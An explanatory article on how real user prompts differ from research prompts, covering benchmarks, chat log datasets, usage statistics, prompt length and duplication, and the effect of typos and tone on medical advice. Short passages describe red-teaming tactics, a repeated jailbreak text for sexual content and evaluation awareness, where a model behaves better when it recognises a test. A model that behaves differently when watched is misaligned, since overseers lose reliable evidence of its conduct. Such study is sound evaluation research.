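# How real user prompts differ from the prompts used to study language models

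## What is a real prompt, what is a research prompt, and why does the difference matter?

A large language model is a computer program that writes replies to text, and the text it receives is called a prompt. Most people who write prompts are ordinary users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted the chatbot ChatGPT by July 2025. Researchers also write prompts, for example to test how well a model reasons or how it responds to a dangerous request. Most published findings about how models behave come from prompts that researchers wrote or chose, and these are often very different from what users type.

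Take a common painkiller and a common blood-pressure drug. A test question about the pair, invented for illustration in the style of a medical exam, might run:

> A 58-year-old man who takes lisinopril for hypertension begins taking ibuprofen daily for knee pain. Which effect is most likely? (A) Poorer control of blood pressure (B) Low blood sugar (C) Hearing loss (D) A raised white cell count

A message from a user, also invented, might run:

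> hi my dads on bp tablets, little pink ones, starts with L i think?? his knee is killing him can he have nurofen or is that the bad one. he already had 2 this morning

Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen, so the message and the exam question may well involve the same pharmacology. But the exam question names both drugs and has one correct answer out of four, so a few lines of code can mark it. The message is an underspecified request, meaning that it omits information needed to tell a good answer from a bad one. The writer doesn't say which tablets the father takes or whether his kidneys are healthy. A good reply might ask, or suggest checking the packet, and it should certainly take into account the two pills already swallowed. A model could answer the exam question correctly every time and still give this family a bad reply.

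Deployment traffic is the input a model receives from its actual users, in a chat product, a coding tool or another company's application. A research prompt is any input that researchers wrote, generated or selected to study a model. In both cases, the model usually reads more than one message. Each message from the user or the model is a turn, and a multi-turn conversation has several turns from each. The prefix is everything before the model's next reply. The company running a product often places its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. Some users code-switch, mixing two or more languages within a message or conversation.

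### Kinds of research prompt

The exam question is a benchmark item, which is a research prompt that has a fixed way of scoring the answer and usually belongs to a published set. Benchmarks are easy to score, and anyone can use them to compare two models on the same questions.

A vignette is a short invented scenario that researchers give a model to see how it judges or responds. For example, the model might have to advise a nurse who notices that a senior colleague has altered a patient's chart. Researchers can make the colleague junior instead of senior, keep every other word the same, and attribute any consistent change in the advice to that edit. This is harder with real messages, which seldom come in pairs that differ in only one detail.

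People write adversarial prompts to make a model fail. They may put a forbidden request inside a story or back it with a false claim of authority, and they may rewrite the prompt many times until a version works. This is usually called "red-teaming".

Some failures appear only after several turns, so researchers also test whole conversations. In a scripted conversation, they write all the user's turns beforehand, so those turns don't depend on the model's replies. A user simulator, which is a language model instructed to play the user, can react to the replies. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) gives its simulator a task that it may not replace and a persona that can affect its vocabulary, knowledge and manner. The conversation with the assistant ends when the simulator emits a closing marker, when it has taken ten turns, or when the transcript is about to pass 30,000 characters. A real user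 stops when the answer is good enough or when something interrupts them.

A simulated conversation can start from a real one. The simulator in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) is given a stated intent and the first message a real person sent, and it writes only the later user turns. The conversation then diverges from the original because the assistant under study replies differently from the one the person used. One measure of how realistic artificial transcripts look is their win rate, which is how often a judge shown one real and one artificial transcript picks the artificial one as real. A win rate of 50% means the judge cannot tell them apart.

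Finally, researchers use real prompts selected for difficulty. OpenAI reports results on Challenging Prompts, a set of user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, treat it as a strong example of traditional testing. The prompts are genuine, including their spelling mistakes, but the set doesn't resemble ordinary traffic because OpenAI chose only prompts that had caused problems. A test can have realistic wording without a realistic mix of prompts, and vice versa.

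### Where knowledge of real prompts comes from

Outsiders learn about real prompts from chat log datasets, which are published collections of real conversations, and from statistics that developers release about their private traffic.

The best-known chat log dataset is probably WildChat. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) put two free chatbots on a public website for AI demonstrations, one running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but in exchange for access they agreed to let the researchers collect their transcripts anonymously, along with the technical headers their browsers sent. *WildChat* (2024) describes the resulting million conversations, which contain more than 2.5 million turns and were collected between April 2023 and the end of April 2024.

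The collection has since grown. The *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* lists 4,743,336 conversations, including toxic ones, and anyone who wants access must explain in detail why their work requires toxic data. The *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M* lists 3,199,860 conversations in the version without toxic material. About a third of the conversations are therefore available only by application, and a researcher who counts harmful requests in the more accessible version will undercount them.

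*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) presents a million conversations from April to August 2023. They come from a demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of rival models. Visitors consented to publication through the site's terms of use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models and tend to try adversarial and explicit prompts early. The dataset therefore falls between real prompts and research prompts, since the writers are real users but many of them were doing amateur research.

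ShareGPT began as a browser extension by Dominic Eccleston that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a permanent link with one click. Its store listing (*ShareGPT*) invited people to share their "wildest" conversations with friends. Its *Privacy Policy* said that it collected conversations so that users could share them, and did not mention research. Others later gathered the conversations through the service's programming interface and posted them as a dataset. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) similarly built *SHARECHAT* from 142,808 newer conversations, taken from publicly shared links on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They object that earlier datasets, collected through a single interface, miss how each commercial product shapes what its users do.

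Developers see far more real prompts but publish far fewer of them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations without reading the messages. Instead, a language model sorted each message into categories. OpenAI's published instructions tell the model to judge, for instance, whether a message is likely to be part of someone's work. "Rewrite this HR complaint" counts as work, but "does ice reduce pimples?" does not. OpenAI now repeats the analysis on a running sample, which in the first version took 100,000 messages a month, and adds statistical noise to the results to protect privacy.

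Anthropic (2026) samples traffic from its Claude models every day for its Economic Index. In its June 2026 report, it says that sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. This makes logs from 2023 a less reliable guide to current use.

Each source leaves people out. WildChat drew mainly developers and others in or near the IT industry. LMSYS-Chat-1M has few people who wanted help with a problem but had no interest in comparing models, and ShareGPT lacks conversations that users kept private. The 2025 ChatGPT study omits business and education accounts, under-18s and people who were not logged in, as the United Nations University points out. OpenAI's running series, *Signals individual data*, also omits the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates technical use. Anthropic's figures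 cover only Claude, and they include outside applications only if those applications connect to Anthropic directly.

Chat logs contain users' actual wording, but they come from an unrepresentative group of people. Developers' statistics cover a far larger population but leave out the text, so researchers cannot go back to the conversations to study a new question. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such publications often address the company's questions rather than those of outside researchers. To address this, Anthropic has so far run a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies and Anthropic collected the data for them.

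### Why the mix of prompts matters

Suppose that a model's traffic divides into several kinds of prompt. Write s for the share of traffic that a kind makes up, and f for the model's failure rate on that kind. The failure rate in deployment is the sum of the products:

F = s₁ × f₁ + s₂ × f₂ + s₃ × f₃ + …

where the shares add up to 1. If the failure in question is a particular behaviour, such as lying to the user, F is its prevalence: how often it occurs per conversation or per turn of deployment traffic.

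The share of each kind of prompt in a test can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A fails on 0.01% of ordinary prompts and 5% of prompts from people in distress, while model B fails on 0.1% and 1%. On a test made up entirely of prompts from people in distress, B ranks first because it fails a fifth as often as A. But if those prompts make up 1% of real traffic, then 100,000 real prompts include 99,000 ordinary ones and 1,000 from people in distress. A fails on about 60 of them (10 + 50) and B on about 109 (99 + 10), so A ranks first on real traffic.

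| Distressed share of traffic | Failures of A per 100,000 | Failures of B per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 | 101 |
| 1% | 60 | 109 |
| 5% | 260 | 145 |

The lines cross at a share of about 2.2%. Above that, B has fewer failures overall, so the narrow test gives the right ranking. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs behind a result and the mix to which someone applies it. Here, a shift of a few percentage points changes which model looks safer.

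Some failures are much worse than others, but a simple count treats them all the same. A clumsy answer about a spreadsheet wastes ten minutes, while a bad answer to a person thinking of suicide can lead to their death. At the 1% share, B is the better choice if one failure with a distressed user counts as more than about 2.2 ordinary failures, and most people would set the weight far higher. Severity can therefore justify the narrow test, but the number of failures to expect can't be estimated from it.

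The formula also depends on f, which a test may get wrong even if the shares are right. A test may give the wrong f for distressed users because its prompts express distress in tidy paragraphs and real people write differently. Or the model may show evaluation awareness, the ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, and behave better than it would with a user. Errors like these can be corrected only with prompts closer to the real ones, because reweighting changes only the shares.

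### Finding the worst and estimating the usual

Tests can be used to find the worst a model can do or to estimate what it usually does, and much confusion about test results comes from mixing up these two purposes. Williams and colleagues observe that developers' pre-release tests generally try to do both at once, using prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

Hard prompts are the right tool for finding a model's worst behavior. A single transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent proves that the model can do so, even if the tester needed 400 attempts. Hard prompts also find failures faster. In the example above, 1,000 distressed prompts would expose about 50 of model A's failures, while 10,000 ordinary ones would expose about one.

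Estimating how a model usually behaves requires a sample of prompts that resembles real traffic. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues take prefixes from recent ChatGPT conversations, have an unreleased model write the next reply to each, and count how often it misbehaves. The sample comes only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and it excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the resulting rates best describe that slice of traffic. Outsiders can try the same method with WildChat as a rougher stand-in.

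A sample of this kind is likely to miss rare catastrophic failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. That rate still matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI keeps its adversarial tests alongside the simulation.

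A tester can use the formula to combine the two by deliberately oversampling the dangerous kinds of prompt and measuring the failure rate on each kind. To get an overall rate, the tester then weights each rate by that kind's true share of traffic and adds the results. Williams and colleagues propose something similar for future versions of their method. This works only if the true shares are known, and for private traffic the developers are the ones who can count them.

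## What do people ask models to do, and how much of it do researchers test?

People mostly ask ChatGPT for advice, writing help and facts. The usual baseline is a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, who studied a random sample of about a million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. In their breakdown, which *What ChatGPT Users Want* reproduces, practical guidance makes up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%, or nearly 80% together. Programming makes up 4.2%. Sherwood News notes that the researchers excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

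OpenAI defines these topics broadly. It counts tutoring, brainstorming and health questions as practical guidance, translation and summaries as writing, and recipes and shopping as seeking information. Tutoring alone accounts for about one message in ten, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. It is more than twice as common as programming.

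OpenAI's newest figures run to September 2026 and rest on a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 files in the release and found large shifts:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
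| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Seeking information now accounts for about a fifth of messages, roughly level with writing, as Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data*.

Technical help, which covers programming, mathematics and data analysis, has lost about two thirds of its share of messages since July 2024. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that Codex, which the series omits, is probably shifting technical work towards coding agents, so some of the missing requests have probably moved there. The number of technical requests may also have grown despite their smaller share. If total messages have more than tripled since July 2024, people now send more technical requests than they did then.

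The mix of users also changed. The share of messages from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6% over the series, while the share from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, individual users had tried about twice as many kinds of task in total as in their first four weeks.

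A trend is safer to read within one series than across two. Chatterji and colleagues put non-work use above 70% by June 2025, but more than a year later it was about 68% in the newer series.

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index sorts Claude conversations by their main output. Explanations account for 17%, documents or reports for 15%, guidance for 11%, and code and technical work for about a sixth. These shares cover the chat product and Cowork, an agent for office tasks, but not the coding agent Claude Code.

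Anthropic's daily samples also show that the mix of conversations changes over the week. Personal conversations make up around 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when business correspondence and slide decks become less common and medical questions and investment advice become more common. Personal conversations most often end in an explanation or a recommendation, and only 6% produce a document, compared with a fifth of work conversations. Some topics also depend on the date. Tax requests were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May, so a researcher who collects prompts during one working week in autumn will get few of them.

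Google published its own study, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026. It analysed 14.65 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026, drawn from the Gemini app, AI Mode (a conversational form of Google Search) and unpaid use of the programming interface that connects outside software to Gemini. In the conversational products, about 86% of interactions were unrelated to work.

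Iscenko and colleagues matched these non-work interactions to the categories of the American Time Use Survey, in which the US government records how people spend their days. The share of interactions about government services and civic obligations was almost twenty times the share of time people spend on them. The study omits paid use of the programming interface, including use by companies that reach Gemini through Google Cloud. It also omits Google Translate, the office programs in Google Workspace and the coding tool Antigravity, so it probably undercounts translation, office writing and programming.

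### Why the figures disagree

Work makes up about a third of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data and 14% of Gemini conversations in Google's. Part of the gap must come from differences between the products, because people who start from a search page tend to ask what they would ask a search engine, while people who open Cowork probably have work to finish, such as a report.

An outside replication supports this explanation. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) applied a method similar to the developers' to 1.67 million English conversations from WildChat and matched the work-related ones to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. Arts occupations ranked first in WildChat, whereas computing had ranked first in an earlier Anthropic index. Somerstep and colleagues judged 47% of the conversations relevant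 to work, which is close to OpenAI's mid-2024 figure for ChatGPT but well above its latest one.

A task's share of use also depends on whether researchers count conversations, messages or text. OpenAI classifies individual user messages, using earlier messages as context, while Anthropic assigns one main output to a whole conversation. Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations concern code and contain 12 user messages each, while the other 90 contain two each. Programming is then 10% of conversations but 40% of messages (120 of 300). If each coding message also contains five times as much text as each of the others, programming makes up 77% of the text.

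Real conversations can differ in length by at least as much. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and Anthropic found that a work conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median one. A typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median, so building an app takes roughly as many tokens as fifteen explanations. Counting user messages instead can understate how much coding agents do, since a single prompt may start a long stretch of work.

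Categories also differ, even within one company. OpenAI's main series groups 23 labels into seven topics, but its analysis of new users used 53 categories. For *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), OpenAI sorted work messages into 165 activities taken from O\*NET. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that decision-making is the most common US work use under that scheme, at 21.6% of requests. The seven topics have no such category, so the same requests must be spread across writing, guidance and the rest. Student essays are also hard to compare, because Anthropic has a separate class for coursework, whereas OpenAI separates only work from everything else.

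The share of programming varies widely as a result:

| Traffic | What counts as programming | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, May 2024 to June 2025 | Messages about programming | 4.2% |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | Messages about programming, mathematics or data analysis | 4.6% |
| ChatGPT, US work messages, 2026 | Messages about computer tasks | 6.7% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations that mainly produce code or technical work | about 17% |
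| Claude, spring 2026 | Usage linked to computer and mathematical occupations | about 30% |

A tester who weights failure rates by share of traffic, as in the formula in the previous section, could justify a weight of 4% or 30% for programming, depending on which product the result is meant to describe.

### What academic datasets missed in 2023

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first large comparison between user requests and research tasks. The researchers took about 51,000 conversations from ShareGPT and split the long ones to get 94,145 samples. GPT-4 named the subject of each sample, summarised the request in a sentence and then described the task in its own words. This produced 13,783 task descriptions, and the researchers merged those with the same meaning, such as "cooking tips" and "recipe suggestions". Three graduate students checked 100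 samples and found none that GPT-4 had labelled entirely wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues analysed 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models. More than two thirds were for question answering or text classification, in which a model assigns a passage to one of several fixed categories. Over 80% drew their text from Wikipedia or the news. ShareGPT users, by contrast, almost always wanted the model to write something freely or to their own specification.

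Six kinds of request stood out because researchers had neglected them or had studied very different tasks under the same names. They were analysis (7.3% of ShareGPT), evaluation (4%), discussion (3.8%), advice (3%), planning (2.7%) and design (2.5%), which together make up about 23%. Researchers studying planning, for example, often asked a model to stack blocks in a given order, while one ShareGPT user wanted a route from London to Nice and back to Calais in an electric car, with charging stops, fixed dates at a few points and no more than five hours of driving a day.

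Coding benchmarks matched real use much more closely. Users asked for new code and for help with bugs, and existing benchmarks tested both. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the match was fairly good, except for broader requests such as simplifying a program or advising on its design.

The study probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. It counts all datasets equally, however often researchers use them, so an obscure collection of film reviews counts as much as a benchmark that every developer reports. Many of the datasets were also made to train small, specialised programs, not to represent chatbot conversations. The ShareGPT conversations are unrepresentative too, because users chose which ones to share. About a fifth of them involve coding, several times the share in the later ChatGPT study.

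### Agent benchmarks and the labour market

Since then, researchers have turned to agents, models that carry out tasks step by step in a browser, a desktop or another working environment. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They built two classifications from O\*NET. One divides work into 23 job families and then into occupations and tasks, and the other divides it into 41 skills, such as getting information. They used GPT-5 to label a sample of 10,288 tasks with every occupation and skill each one involved. In a check on 90 tasks, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

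The benchmark tasks cluster heavily in computer and mathematical work, which by Wang and colleagues' count employs 7.6% of US workers. Other fields get little attention even where most of the work already happens on a computer:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

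Benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each skill by its importance in each job. They hardly test dealing with other people, which most jobs require. Benchmark tasks can also be simpler than the work they represent, as 27% require only one skill.

Wang and colleagues compare benchmarks with the work people do for a living, which differs from what people ask models to do. The benchmarks' tilt towards programming looks less extreme when compared with usage, at least for Claude. Anthropic links roughly 30% of Claude usage to computer and mathematical occupations, and only 4% of sessions to management. A benchmark that matched the US labour market would therefore be a poor match for Claude's current traffic, but it could usefully show whether agents can do work that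 people don't yet use them for.

Somerstep and colleagues tried to base their test scenarios on real usage instead. They took nine occupations that appear often in WildChat and had a model, Kimi K2.5, write almost 5,000 workplace scenarios based on those occupations' O\*NET tasks. Each scenario came with an answer key listing the software tools an agent should call and the details it should enter. When Kimi K2.5 attempted the scenarios, it made about 60% of the required calls correctly. It did better at following the overall sequence of steps, averaging 4.08 out of 5.

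This brings the choice of occupations closer to real use, but the requests are still artificial. Kimi K2.5 wrote the scenarios, attempted them and simulated the tools' responses, so the test may miss requests that model wouldn't generate. The occupations also come from a free public chatbot, where few people would have been running long agent tasks.

### Reasons to test uncommon tasks

Researchers can reasonably test a rare task more than its share of usage would suggest if the task is economically valuable or a failure would be severe. Anthropic finds that work conversations linked to the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those linked to the worst-paid third. If pay is any guide to value, counting conversations gives the most valuable work too little weight.

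Dangerous requests may not show up in usage reports. To protect privacy, Iscenko and colleagues discard any group of similar interactions that comes from fewer than ten users. If three people asked for help with a nerve agent, their requests could disappear from the data, and a test set built to match the published shares would contain no such requests.

Current usage also depends on what models can already do. People give up on tasks that keep going wrong, so a benchmark that copied today's traffic would favour tasks that models already do well. Demand can grow quickly once a feature works. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) describes multimedia as the fastest-growing use. A test based on July 2024 traffic would have given images and other media a weight of 2%, less than a quarter of their present share.

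Tasks with checkable answers also allow more precise measurements. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of tasks and model B on 84%. If a program can check the answers perfectly, the expected gap is four points. If the judge is a person or another model that gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, the expected measured rates become 74% and 77.2%, and the gap shrinks to 3.2 points. The tester then needs about twice as many tasks to detect the difference with the same confidence. If the judge's errors are systematic, for instance because it scores longer answers higher, adding tasks won't correct them.

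Wang and colleagues accept part of this defence. They say that checkable tasks have helped methods improve rapidly, and that better software skills can speed up other kinds of work because so many jobs depend on software. But they think researchers concentrate on programming mainly because coding tasks are easy to specify and mark.

A benchmark can cover a wider range of work with fewer tasks. WebShop, a benchmark about buying things in a simulated online shop, has 12,251 tasks in 8.7% of the job families. GDPval, which draws its tasks from 44 occupations, has 220 tasks in 47.8% of them.

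## How long, how messy and how repetitive are real prompts?

A benchmark can cover the right tasks but present them in a form that users rarely use. Length is the easiest difference to measure. *WildChat* compares its user messages with those in other collections, including Alpaca, a set of training prompts written by a language model, and Dolly, written by experts.

| Collection | Authors of the prompts | Mean tokens per user message | Standard deviation |
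|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 15 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors comparing models | 70 | 143 |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 261 |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 296 | 1,609 |

The WildChat mean is a poor guide to the length of a typical message. The standard deviation, which measures how widely lengths vary, is more than five times the mean. Since lengths can't be negative, a few very long messages, probably containing pasted documents, must be raising the mean. For example, a collection in which 98% of messages had 60 tokens and 2% had about 12,000 would have nearly the same mean and standard deviation.

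These two figures also allow a rough estimate of the median, the length that half of all messages fall below. If lengths follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, then

median = mean / √(1 + (SD / mean)²) = 296 / √(1 + (1,609 / 296)²) ≈ 54 tokens

or about 40 words of English. On the same assumption, roughly a third of messages have fewer than 20 words. Real counts agree. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, discarded prompts that short from 3.86 million English ones in the larger WildChat release, and lost 34% of them.

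Median prompt length varies greatly with the task and the product. Among the prompts that remained, those asking for a story had a median of 114 words, and the middle half ran from 53 to 309. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examines 1,000 real queries to a Danish system that answers questions from a collection of documents. The median query had 5.5 words, and only 21% were well-formed sentences. Artificial queries written to sound conversational had a median of 14 words. A set of artificial keyword queries had a median of 6, close to that of the real queries, but 95% of the set was in keyword style, compared with 40% of the real queries.

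Chat benchmarks also differ in prompt length. Prompts average about 92 tokens in MT-Bench, whose questions people wrote for the benchmark, and about 499 in WildBench, whose prompts come from WildChat conversations. WildBench doesn't show how long ordinary prompts are, though, because its makers selected difficult ones, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. Whether a method seems to work can depend on which of the two benchmarks is used. When Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on the content of users' complaints, the models improved on MT-Bench but not on WildBench.

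### How many turns a conversation has

Only about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one exchange, and 3.7% have more than ten. In Sheahan and Carroll's random sample of about 100,000 conversations, about 67% had two user turns or fewer.

These figures date from 2023 and 2024. Anthropic finds that a blog post or article takes a median of 13 rounds in Claude chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has one human prompt. The requests are similar, but people leave far more of the work to the coding agent.

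After their first message, users often give feedback on the model's answer, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Benchmarks made of single questions contain no such messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in a small set of multi-turn conversations, and found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages from WildChat and 43 of 74 from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Turn counts also miss users who start over in a new conversation. Deshmukh and colleagues traced revisions of story prompts in WildChat and found that 94.2% began a new conversation. A user who tries eight versions of a story may therefore appear as eight one-turn conversations.

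### Greetings, copies and small edits

About 3% of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample consist of a single greeting. On Chatbot Arena, variants of "hi" in different languages make up 2.1% of prompts, according to Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*.

That analysis covers 355,575 comparisons between models, made from May to December 2024. Arena converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity reached 0.7. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day. Many of the rest were greetings, questions that one person asked several pairs of models, or well-known trick questions. In the week of an update to GPT-4o in August 2024, many people asked how many r's there are in "strawberry".

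Less than 1% of Arena prompts matched an item in a popular benchmark, so a model that has memorised benchmark answers would gain little from them on Arena. Even people who come to test models, then, seldom ask benchmark questions.

Story prompts are far more repetitive. Deshmukh and colleagues collected 275,635 of them from WildChat and compared the three-token sequences in their first 300 tokens. They linked two prompts if the prompts shared at least half of their combined distinct sequences. 68,271 prompts had no link to another, so about three quarters belonged to groups of near-duplicates. Users most often changed the plot, but they also swapped characters or moved the story to another fictional universe, for example from *Dragon Ball Z* to *Gilmore Girls*.

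A few people write most of these prompts. The median internet address contributed two, while the mean was 19. Copying adds to the repetition. One text for getting around the model's restrictions on sexual content appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 users. Some repeated prompts probably come from scripts, and researchers often remove these before studying how people write. For example, in *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) filtered out consecutive conversations that were too similar or began too close together.

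Whether to remove duplicates depends on the purpose. A tester estimating how common something is should keep the duplicates that users actually sent, because they are part of the traffic. Arena removes repeated greetings before it ranks models, since thousands of replies to "hi" are little help in judging which model is better.

Duplicates also make estimates look more precise than they are. The story prompts form 22,999 groups plus the 68,271 single prompts. If every prompt in a group led to the same result, the full set would provide no more information than about 91,000 independent prompts, and a margin of error calculated from all 275,635 prompts would be too small by a factor of at least 1.7.

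### How people word requests

To study wording separately from subject, Zhu and colleagues divided each of 211,414 opening messages from WildChat into four parts: the request, the context, any role assigned to the model, and the remaining words that frame the request. They left out plain factual questions. In one example, the user types "2 page summary:", pastes in a research paper and adds "no extra words just show the paragraphs", with no greeting or "please".

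Bare commands of this kind are common. Zhu and colleagues applied the same method to requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of the question site Stack Exchange, and found that people use fewer words to frame a request to a model than to another person, even when bare commands are excluded. Among 2,092 long-term users, the twentieth conversation was more likely than the first to combine a request with context, and less likely to consist of requests alone. A test set that imitates newcomers may therefore represent regular users poorly.

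Coding prompts differ in a similar way. *RealSWE* (2026) compares real coding requests with SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of software repairs. The real requests are mostly casual commands, while the benchmark's prompts are mostly formal descriptions of problems.

Some errors change what a message means. In Arabic, a missing dot can turn one word into another. Users also run words together or mix dialect into the standard language. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes 20,000 training examples built around misspellings with more than one plausible correction. They were meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a guess could mislead, but the developers did not use them in the final training run.

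### Whether typos and tone change the answer

Controlled experiments take a prompt, alter its surface and check whether the answer changes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, inserted keyboard errors into MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at three rates. The accuracy of four models fell as follows:

| Model | No typos | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.4 | Rate 0.7 |
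|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 58.7% | 54.0% | 50.1% |

GPT-5.2 lost less than a point at the lowest rate, which is probably the closest to ordinary typing. Scores fell more on tasks that depend on exact instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows requirements such as a word limit, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.784 to 0.529 at the highest rate.

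Imitated beginner's English lowered MMLU scores more than typos did. GPT-5.2 scored between 68.8% and 73.7% on the rewritten questions, depending on the first language of the learners being imitated. But the rewriting deliberately used the most basic level of English, and simplifying an exam question that much may remove information needed to answer it.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports tests of how well 41 models sort short requests by purpose. Among the 28 that performed adequately on clean text, typos did the most harm, removing punctuation had a negligible effect, and putting text in lower case had no measurable effect. The most accurate model on clean text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a later version of the same model, so accuracy on clean text was a poor predictor of robustness.

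The medical results are more worrying. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways without changing the clinical facts. They sent the messages to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med, and recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or have a test or referral. Models sometimes change their advice when asked the same thing twice, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened.

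Typos changed the advice on whether a patient should manage at home in an additional 7.0% of cases, extra spaces in 6.4% and lower case in 6.0%. "Colourful" language, meaning a more dramatic or colloquial style, changed it in 12.9%. It also raised the rate at which this advice wrongly reduced care by 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for typos. In a separate test of diagnosis, Gourabathina and colleagues found that typos lowered accuracy by about seven points, whether the model read a written case or talked to a simulated patient.

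In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected recommendations from ten physicians as well as five models. On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians. Colourful language lowered its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

A rewrite might accidentally make a patient sound more ill, which would justify different advice. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the majority of physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewrite. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen's by 13.0. This suggests that the models' sensitivity to rewriting is real, but some of GPT-4o's larger drop in the first analysis may reflect changes in meaning.

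The two studies disagree about the direction of the errors. The first stresses care that models wrongly withheld, while the second finds that models more often recommended care patients didn't need. They used different models and measures, and the earlier paper cautions against expecting any particular change to recur. The findings support the claim that style affects medical advice, but they don't show which patients generally get too little care. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also old by now, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

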